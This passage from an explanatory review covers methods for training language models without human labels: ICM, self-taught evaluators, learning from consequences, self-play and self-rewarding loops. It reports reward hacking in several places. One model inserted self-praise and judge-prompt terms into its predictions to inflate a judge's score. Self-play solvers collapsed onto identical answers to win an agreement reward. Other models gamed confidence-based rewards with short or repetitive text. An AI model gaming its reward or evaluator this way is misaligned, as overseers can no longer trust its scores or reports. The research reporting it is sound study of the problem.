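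The result still matters because GPT-4o, a stronger model with extensive preference training, produced labels no better than those of the single annotators. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data in GPT-4o's training may limit its judgement.

The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs, these labels trained a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model produced the assistant. A second assistant learned from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The two scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from Claude 4 Opus's production reward model, so no person compared the two assistants, and human preferences probably influenced the model that scored them.

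Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models directly on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Sonnet's reward model did better when trained on 5,000 ICM labels than on 512 human labels, but it did best with 5,000 human labels. On two of the hardest parts of the test, most reward models did little better than guessing, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. Human labels therefore added something that the strong model didn't produce on its own. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels worked slightly better than the same number of human labels.

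### Random labels also help

Much of ICM's success on these tests may come simply from showing the model what the task is. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) tested prompts containing a few examples with random labels. Depending on the task, this alone closed 53–93% of the gap between a model that sees no examples and one that sees many correct ones. On Alpaca, one example with a random label worked almost as well as several with correct labels, so beating human labels there is a fairly easy test.

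They then built a method that needs less compute and borrows two features of ICM. It uses the model's predictions as examples for its next round of predictions, and it removes contradictions. The method closed 83–100% of the gap. But when they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about ten points, while the model's own labels mostly gave no improvement. In some runs, accuracy fell to 50–55%. The researchers, who included one of ICM's authors, suggest that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels. They didn't test ICM itself at that size.

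They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The rule for contradictions relied on knowing which answers were correct, because it required all the false answers to a question to receive the same label. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule labelled the other false answers correctly too. The 90.9% result was therefore not obtained entirely without labels.

ICM was also hard to reproduce. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 examples. A developer with no trusted labels wouldn't know when to stop.

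### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one experiment to make their own method, ICM, fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", which they counted as the correct choice. They then used ICM with Llama 3 70B to label the pairs, asking the model only which poem was better. The labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

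The model could have found the word "sun" if prompted to. It failed because its criteria for a good poem don't involve the sun, and the unlabelled pairs contain no evidence that this reader's do. More pairs or a longer search wouldn't help, since the same pairs would be just as consistent with a reader who prefers poems about the moon.

Many domains have preferences of this kind. Suppose the members of a cooking forum like short answers with weights in grams, and dislike being told to buy equipment. A model that has read enough of the forum may have learned these preferences. Otherwise it will probably label the pairs by a general idea of good cooking advice, and those labels could predict one another just as well. U(D) would then be high, and the method would not reveal that the labels were wrong for this forum. Writing the forum's preferences into the claim might solve the problem, but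 a person would then have supplied them. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar use for ICM, in which people write the principles, ICM labels which response follows them better, and people check that the model interpreted the principles as intended.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain the limit mathematically. They study a measure closely related to mutual predictability, the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, and prove a guarantee on accuracy. The guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers, so the search only brings out supervision that the pretrained model already contained.

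One of their examples concerns sauces. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to what people put on burgers and fries:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

For burgers alone, mustard is more probable (0.35) than mayonnaise (0.30). But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, at 0.30, compared with 0.175 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the most probable combination helps with facts, where the true answers usually fit together. With preferences, it could mean choosing the taste of one consistent minority. The most coherent set of labels would not show that 70% of the people in this example never use mayonnaise, as a representative survey would.

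### Widely shared moral judgements

If ICM depends on what the pretrained model already knows, it should do well on judgements that most people share. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four base models. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements from crowdworkers, ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones, and slightly better for three of the models.

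The results were more uneven on ETHICS, a test that covers several kinds of moral reasoning. On commonsense cases, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, ICM raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two events is more pleasant, the same model's accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%. In one pair of events, a child either giggles through an afternoon of hide-and-seek or gets tired enough to nap without whining. An annotator's choice between them seems closer to a personal preference than to a moral rule.

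ETHICS also favours the method because it excludes cases on which annotators disagreed. The annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, whose views are probably common in the models' training text. High accuracy on these cases doesn't mean a model can label moral questions on which communities disagree.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested social bias by asking whether each of 213 groups of people has, or should have, various human rights. For statements about the rights groups actually have, ICM made errors in 4.1% of cases, compared with 11.97% for the base models and 9.85% for their chat versions. Coherence may be especially useful here, since it favours giving the same answer for every group. But the test counts denying that a group has a right as an error, even though some groups lack rights in practice. Part of the improvement may therefore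 reflect more uniform answers rather than better moral judgement.

### Less tidy data

The datasets in ICM's main experiments had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, no feature more noticeable than truth, and a correct answer for every example. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn. They used a method that needs less compute than ICM, feeding a model's predictions back to it as examples, and left out the step that removes contradictions. They also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Some probes learned without labels, and others from labelled examples of an easier task. No method did well on all three challenges.

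The first change was to add distracting features. The models had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt now said that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and rewriting it in a different tense changed accuracy by less than two.

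Sometimes the labels matched the distraction better than the intended question. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except a group of probes voting together gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, that group did no better than the other methods, and most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. The prompt stated what to look for in both cases, so clear instructions may not be enough to make a model apply the intended standard. For preference pairs, length or a confident tone could be a similar distraction.

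The second change was to unbalance the training data. The methods were trained on sets of computer command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then had to separate safe sequences from malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The best score, 0.87, came from a probe on Llama 3.1 70B trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. In this case, labels from an unrelated domain were more useful than unlabelled data from the target domain. But the same kind of probe scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

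Unbalanced training data didn't always hurt. On maths problems, two kinds of probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, but much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both extremes to cause trouble.

The third change added questions with no correct answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths solutions, which is 50% if a method treats the two kinds of question alike. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026),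 reports that the method of feeding predictions back ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct.

That last failure is probably the most relevant to preference data. Many comparisons between two good answers have no correct label until somebody decides whose preferences count, and a method that must label every pair will label these too. The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and ICM's search might have handled some of the changes better. But the researchers also point out that people would most want such methods where they can't check the labels, so a failure could go unnoticed.

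### Pairs with a known better answer

Another way to avoid human labels is to write one response that is worse on purpose. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used this idea to train a judge:

1. A language model answers a user's question.
2. It writes a similar but different question and answers that one well.
3. The second answer counts as the worse response to the original question.
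4. The judge compares the two responses up to fifteen times, explaining its reasoning each time.
5. The researchers keep one explanation that reached the right verdict, or drop the pair if there is none.
6. They fine-tune the judge on these explanations and repeat from step 4 with the improved judge.

If the first question is why a cheese soufflé collapsed, the second might be how to stop a chocolate soufflé from sticking to its dish. An answer to the second question could be accurate and well written, but it wouldn't explain the collapse. Asking the model to write a bad answer instead led to a RewardBench score about three points lower.

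Over five rounds of training on the constructed pairs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Training the same model as a judge on human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset gave 85.6% after one round and 87.0% at best. A conventional reward model trained on those human labels scored 88.8%, so the constructed pairs worked about as well as human labels, but not clearly better.

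People still contributed a good deal. They had written the questions, which came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and both models had already been instruction-trained. Mixtral wrote the answers and also supplied the explanations for the first round, so the judge began by learning from another model. The researchers say the method needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences.

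Later work extends the approach. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains reward models for responses about images without human labels. It builds on an earlier method for text that treats the real continuation of a web page as better than one taken from another page. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge to give consistent verdicts and critiques, also without human-labelled training data.

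A judge trained on constructed pairs learns only about the kind of fault that someone chose to build into them. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, that fault was answering the wrong question, which is a fault in almost any domain. The trained judge improved less at predicting which of two ordinary answers people had preferred. Its agreement with people rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2's test pairs, and only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons. A developer could teach a judge the cooking forum's taste this way by having a model rewrite good answers with cups instead of grams, but would first have to know that the forum prefers grams.

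## Can a model learn from the results of its own actions instead?

A model can learn from the results of its own actions when those results are clear, as when a program prints an output or a shopping site loads the next page. Training on such results has helped models reach goals more often, sometimes with far fewer human examples. But unless a result includes a person's reaction, it seldom shows whether anyone wanted the goal or liked how the model reached it. Such reactions are still human feedback, but they come from users instead of paid labellers.

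### Rewards from the world

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for learning this way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer without seeing its results. They argue that a model trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy the raters don't appreciate. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured strength for a new material. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

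Grounded rewards can also come from people. A user who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton consider better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They say that experience and human data aren't exact opposites.

To let users steer the model, they propose a reward that combines measurements according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might be

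reward = w₁ × heart-rate improvement + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × steps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each measurement runs from 0 to 1 and the weights start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A week of hard walking and poor sleep, with measurements of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, scores 0.68. A gentler week, with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, scores 0.56. If the user reports being exhausted after the hard week, the system could change the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The hard week would then score 0.45 and the gentler one 0.65. The model learns from the measurements every day, while the user's occasional reports adjust the weights, so a little human data could guide a lot of learning.

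Silver and Sutton sketch this method but don't test it. The correction comes only after something has gone wrong, and it depends on the user noticing and reporting the problem. It also works only if some combination of the measurements matches what the user wants. For example, no weighting of heart rate, sleep and steps would teach the model to stop nagging. Silver and Sutton accept that their method doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

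### Learning from consequences without a reward

Many environments return no score. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model on whatever the environment does return. They start with expert demonstrations, which record the right action at each step of a task. At each step, the model proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry them out and record what happens.

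They use these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what follows each action, such as the error message after an invalid date, and then learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action with the results of the expert's and explains why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation and the expert's action together. In one example, a shopper has a $20 budget, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt and the model proposes a $30 red one. The model then explains that the red shirt exceeds the budget.

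The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B completed four kinds of task.

| Task | No extra training (%) | Imitation only (%) | World modelling (%) | Self-reflection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 25.0 | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 0.0 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

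On all eight benchmarks, both methods beat imitation for all three models tested. The gain was sometimes larger on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. For example, world modelling raised Llama's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1% on ALFWorld tasks outside the training domain. But on altered tool-use tasks, the same model improved only from 6.7% to 8.0% at best.

Seeing the results seems to matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing alternatives or their results, its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%, far below plain imitation. The researchers also turned the records into preference pairs, with the expert's action preferred. DPO on these pairs reached 53.1% on WebShop before training collapsed.

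Early experience needs less expert data than imitation does, but it still needs some. With an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld, it beat imitation of the full set. The demonstrations also supply the standard for judging actions. The $30 shirt is a bad choice because of the shopper's budget, not because of anything on its page, and the researchers had already told the model in the prompt that the expert's choice was better.

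### Self-play and the filter that kept it stable

Self-play needs no demonstrations. A model plays two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them, and reinforcement learning trains both. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, investigated why such training often breaks down. Their proposer, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs with inputs, and the same model as solver predicted what each program would print. They varied three things:

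- **The filter on problems.** When it was on, a program entered the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any readable program entered.
- **The solver's reward.** This was either a match with the program's real output or agreement among sixteen answers, a relative of majority voting. If twelve of the sixteen answers were the same, each of the twelve earned 0.75, right or wrong.
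- **The proposer's reward.** This was one minus the solver's success rate, so harder problems earned more. The researchers measured success against either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small invented programming language with fifteen operations, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

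| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python (%) | Small language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14 | 53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71 | 61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 67 | 63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 67 | 60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Real output | Claimed output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.2 | 38 |
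| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, a solver rewarded only for agreement did nearly as well as one rewarded for correct answers, as long as the filter was used. Without the filter, accuracy fell almost to zero under every reward.

The unfiltered runs failed for two reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer sixteen times whatever the problem. After about 200 steps, they agreed almost completely but were almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for instance because it depended on random ordering. A correct prediction might not match the program's next run, so the reward was a poor measure of accuracy.

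The small language rules out unstable programs, and there the solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter. The claim by Pu and colleagues that filtering matters more than the reward is therefore strongest for Python, since the reward made a large difference in the small language when the filter was off. With the filter on, the gains were only seven to ten points on a test of 150 problems, so chance may explain part of them.

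Without filtering, when the solver was rewarded for agreement, training unexpectedly collapsed sooner with a proposer rewarded against real outputs than with one rewarded against its own claims. The researchers attribute this to the first proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged faster.

They also tested a leaky filter, using agreement for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer. Python accuracy was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% when 5% of invalid programs got through, 65.1% at 20% and 0.4% at 40%. The problem was visible earlier in the training data, where the gap between agreement and correctness had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44 with a 5% leak. It was not visible on a broader set of tests, where the model scored 32.9% with a 40% leak, slightly above its starting score. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general risk of closed training loops,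 whose parts can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or falls.

The exact threshold is less certain. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter, although the same leak had done little harm when present from the start. Even with the strict filter, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the training data. The researchers suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

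The filter checked only whether each problem had a definite answer, not whether the solver's answer was right. This worked because a Python interpreter can run a program twice and compare the outputs. A proposer could also write many questions about cooking, but no interpreter can establish which of them have a definite answer.

### When a judge scores the result

Some results are too varied for a simple rule to check, so developers use a judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that predict what a computer environment will return after an action, such as the text in a terminal after a command. A judge scored each prediction using a rubric for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, with a total of 5 to 25 points.

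During training, the model learned to include self-praise in its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

The team limited this partly with a rule-based check. For some examples, a program tested the prediction and gave it 0 or 25 points, and the team weighted the judge's score and the program's nine to one. They also had the judge require an exact match when only one output was possible, and showed it the model's prediction but not its reasoning.

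The rule-based check alone probably couldn't have stopped the model from raising its reward through self-praise. If the reward was a simple weighted average, passing the check added 2.5 points, while self-praise that raised the judge's score by three points would have added 2.7. Self-praise can't change the result of the check, but the judge's score still needs protection from it.

The team also used these models to train agents in simulated environments, and reported larger gains than from training in real environments alone. An agent trained this way learns from predicted results, so it can learn the simulator's mistakes.

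### What a result leaves out

Suppose a cooking forum asks for a program that converts recipes from cups to grams. A test can enter two cups of flour and compare the answer with a table of weights. If the program passes, that conversion is correct. The test doesn't show whether members also want a pinch of salt in grams, or would accept a program that stores the answers to the test recipes instead of calculating them.

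Now suppose a member asks for help with a message to a friend whose father has died. Software can confirm that the message arrived, but whether it was a good message depends on how the friend takes it. Judging that requires the friend's reaction, and even then the friend may send a polite thank-you for a message that hurt.

Advice about a collapsed soufflé has both a physical result and an effect on the cook. A model could learn a lot from seeing whether the next soufflé rises, over many such cases, but those results wouldn't show whether the cook minded being told to buy an oven thermometer. The cook's behaviour, such as never returning, can reveal some of this without a rating, but that is also a person's reaction.

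### Learning from users' reactions

Users often give feedback during a conversation. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for explicit feedback in public chatbot conversations and estimated that about 30% of chats contain it (77 of the 223 they examined). They counted 101 cases. The user repeated or rephrased the request in 37 of them and asked for clarification in 24. Only nine cases were positive.

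This is human feedback gathered in another way. It saves developers the cost of asking for labels, but people still supply the judgement. A model usually has to interpret what they wrote, which adds errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model that identified 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 matched the human annotation. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers that had received positive feedback, and a human annotator preferred the result to the original model 77% of the time. However, the original had not been trained as an assistant, so almost any good chat examples might have helped.

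Later work trains reward models on such reactions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted users' follow-up messages into four levels, from rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). Their reward model predicts the level for a new response:

score = 1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The eight-billion-parameter version, trained on 186,000 reactions, matched recorded human preferences 62.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It scored 69.7% on a test designed to mislead models with style and length, where the best conventional model scored 62.8%. The conventional models were built on older language models, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. Training on the same amount of data from ten times as many users gave better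 results, which suggests that variety among people matters.

Users' reactions can also be misleading. People often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns that refusing is bad. Peng and colleagues had another language model find and correct 572 such labels. With the corrections, their smaller reward model recognised the better response to harmful requests 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%, but its accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The reactions had correctly recorded what those users wanted. The developers overruled them using their own safety standard, which more reactions would not have supplied.

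A complaint can also show how to improve an answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its answer using the user's follow-up, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrite. This raised average accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users in that experiment were simulated, and their comments, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", were based on earlier human annotations.

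Their other method summarises each user's past conversations and has a reward model choose answers to suit that person. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but it relied on an existing reward model. In the summaries, 49.9% of 5,000 users seemed to prefer full answers and 36.0% concise ones, so a single standard would miss many users' preferences.

In a new domain, such reactions become available only after people start using the model there, and most of them don't indicate whether the answer was good. Peng and colleagues found that about 82% of the follow-up messages in their sample expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer. For example, a cook may ask about something else next whether the soufflé rose or collapsed again.

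## Do repeated rounds correct the starting model's errors or entrench them?

Repeated rounds mostly entrench the starting model's errors when the reward is the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. Accuracy often rises at first, because the model becomes more consistent on questions where it already favoured the right answer. It usually falls again after longer training on large sets of problems. Several remedies delay or prevent the fall, but they seldom get the model to switch from a wrong answer to the right one. The clearest exception so far is a puzzle whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

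### How confidence reinforces itself

Suppose a user asks a model whether to open the oven early to check on a soufflé. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and "yes" is bad advice. Training then rewards each answer with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Under a KL penalty, as before, the best new policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With r equal to the log-probability, this becomes

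new probability ∝ reference × e^(log(reference) / β) = reference^(1 + 1/β)

If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so "yes" rises to 0.69. If each new model then serves as the reference for the next round, "yes" rises to 0.84 and then to 0.96. A weaker penalty speeds this up, and with β at 0.1, "yes" reaches 0.99 in a single round. In both cases "yes" rises because it started with the higher probability, even though it is wrong.

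This process, called sharpening, can still raise accuracy. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on six such questions and 0.4 on another four. A randomly drawn answer is right 52% of the time at first and 59% of the time after three rounds, although the model's most probable answer hasn't changed on any question. On the four questions where that answer is wrong, the chance of a right answer has fallen from 40% to 4%.

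The model's most likely answer can change if the model words it in several ways, because the reward applies to complete responses. Suppose the model has two wordings for "yes", each with probability 0.3, and one for "no", with probability 0.4. Three rounds then raise the probability of "no" to 0.83, which corrects the model's error if "no" is right but introduces one if "yes" is right.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) developed the sharpening account in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* to explain why self-training works. They accept that self-training can't create information the model lacks. But because a model writes one token at a time, its most likely complete response can be very hard to find, even though the model can easily compute the probability of any response it is given. Training on the most probable of many samples makes that response easy to produce.

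Huang and colleagues drew fifty responses per question and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than taking the most likely token at each step. For one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to competition maths problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Sharpening helps when correct responses are more probable. Their theory assumes this condition, so it can't show that the condition will hold in a new domain.

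### What fades over the rounds

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to many rounds. They measure the starting model with a policy condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

If the most likely response has probability 0.6, κ is 1.67. Long responses have much larger values of κ. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, κ is about 38,000.

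Their first theorem concerns a single round. A round fails on a prompt if the resulting model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. Fu and colleagues construct a hard case in which every method has a failure rate of at least roughly

√(κ₀ × log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ is the starting model's condition number, n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that training can choose among. If κ₀ × log|Π| is 10,000, for example, a method needs about a million samples to bring this limit down to 10%.

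Their second theorem gives an upper limit after T rounds. The chance that the model gives its own most likely response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the runner-up. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Only the second term in the square brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially with T. If n is 10,000, c is 0.01 and κ₀ is 50, the bracket is 17.1 after one round, 12.1 after two and 10.6 after three, and it approaches 10 as rounds continue.

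Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds robustly overcome a poor start, but their own definitions weaken this. Because c also covers the starting model, 1/c is at least as large as κ₀. The term that fades over the rounds is therefore never larger than the permanent one, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model has very low confidence on even one prompt, c stays low and the bound stays high.

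The theorem also assumes that training can reach a model that solves each round exactly, that the KL penalty is weak, and that every prompt has a single most likely response in every round. Fu and colleagues work out the details for a simple linear model and say that extending the guarantees to full Transformers is still an open problem.

For preference data, the definition of success matters more than any of these assumptions. Under the theorem, a probability of 0.96 on "yes" in the soufflé example is a success, because the theorem measures only whether the model strongly prefers one response. The proof works by showing that each new model puts most of its probability on the response the previous model preferred. Later models therefore become more confident but keep the starting model's preferences. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim to match an outside preference. They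 also call the process a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its biases, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is one.

Huang and colleagues had used the same number, which they called the coverage coefficient, to show how many samples one round of sharpening needs. Both sets of theorems use log-probability as the reward. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop instead prompted the model to judge its own responses, so the loop can correct errors that sharpening would entrench, but only where the model judges better than it writes.

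### Gains that turn into losses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model is trained on its own confidence for a long time. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally compares a model's answers with an answer key, which the unsupervised version removes. The paper studies tasks with checkable answers and explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues', so its results are only indirect evidence about preferences in chat or cooking.

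They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on about 17,000 maths problems with five different rewards.

| Reward | How it scores a response | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | How far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, on average | Accuracy declined gradually |
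| Probability | The product of all its token probabilities | Responses became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log-probability of its tokens | Text became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | How little uncertainty there is about each next token, on average | Text became repetitive |

The probability reward favours short responses because each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.95 give 0.006. The reward in Huang's and Fu's theorems is the logarithm of this product, so it ranks responses in the same order. Averaging over tokens removes the length penalty, but a model can then raise its score by repeating predictable phrases.

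At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per problem. These choices changed how soon accuracy fell, but it eventually fell under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination they found, accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the data.

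With majority voting, training provably converges on the answer that was most common at the start, provided that the same answer keeps winning the vote. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, an answer with an initial probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three full updates, much as it does with the log-probability reward. In practice, each update makes only part of this change.

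They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already rated most likely. In another test, they trained the model on problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems it had corrected when trained on them directly, so its confidence was probably already higher for the right answers.

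The starting model also affected how soon training collapsed. Among small Qwen models, a version that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout, while a base model's reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues propose using a short run of self-training to choose a starting model. This requires correct answers, because they define the point of collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the correct ones, although they say the method needs no answer key.

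### Why small training sets were safer

Sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls so far, because in the example with ten questions it would make accuracy level off at 60%. A large fall means either that the model's favourite answers to some questions changed from right to wrong or that the model stopped giving usable answers.

Training on fewer problems may make collapse less likely. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for the same 600 steps. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems three times, training never collapsed with 32 and always did with 512. The model trained on 32 problems also moved about half as far from its starting probabilities as the one trained on 512. He et al. suggest that, with a small training set, the model memorises a few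 answers without changing its general behaviour.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes matched the correct answers, so the errors on those problems had become entrenched. Yet the model's scores on two sets of competition problems improved. Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning, since earlier work they discuss attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format.

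Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more detailed explanation for the effect of size. Some changes to a network affect all its answers in the same way, for example by making one number or format more likely everywhere. In a simplified model with N problems and two possible answers, Ding writes

change in one problem's preference = (1/N) × its own push + λ² × the average push from all problems

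where λ is the strength of the shared effect. As N grows, each problem's own term shrinks but the shared term doesn't. At first, the pushes from problems with different favourite answers cancel out. Random sampling then tips the balance slightly, and the imbalance grows as long as most problems are undecided, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. If the shared term grows fast enough, every problem ends up with the same answer, including those the model originally got right.

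In simulations with λ at 0.1 and starting preferences of 62%, collapse became likely at about 536 problems. This number is close to He and colleagues' threshold only by coincidence, because Ding chose the value of λ. When the model started with more than 79% confidence on every problem, it never collapsed.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. Removing the shared effect prevented collapse, and adding it back restored it, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Predicting collapse was harder. One network with almost no risk according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems, the network no longer gave the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

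### Asking the question twice

An obvious remedy is to make the reward less dependent on the model's current answers to a single wording. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried three ways of doing this:

1. The model answers a question and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other.
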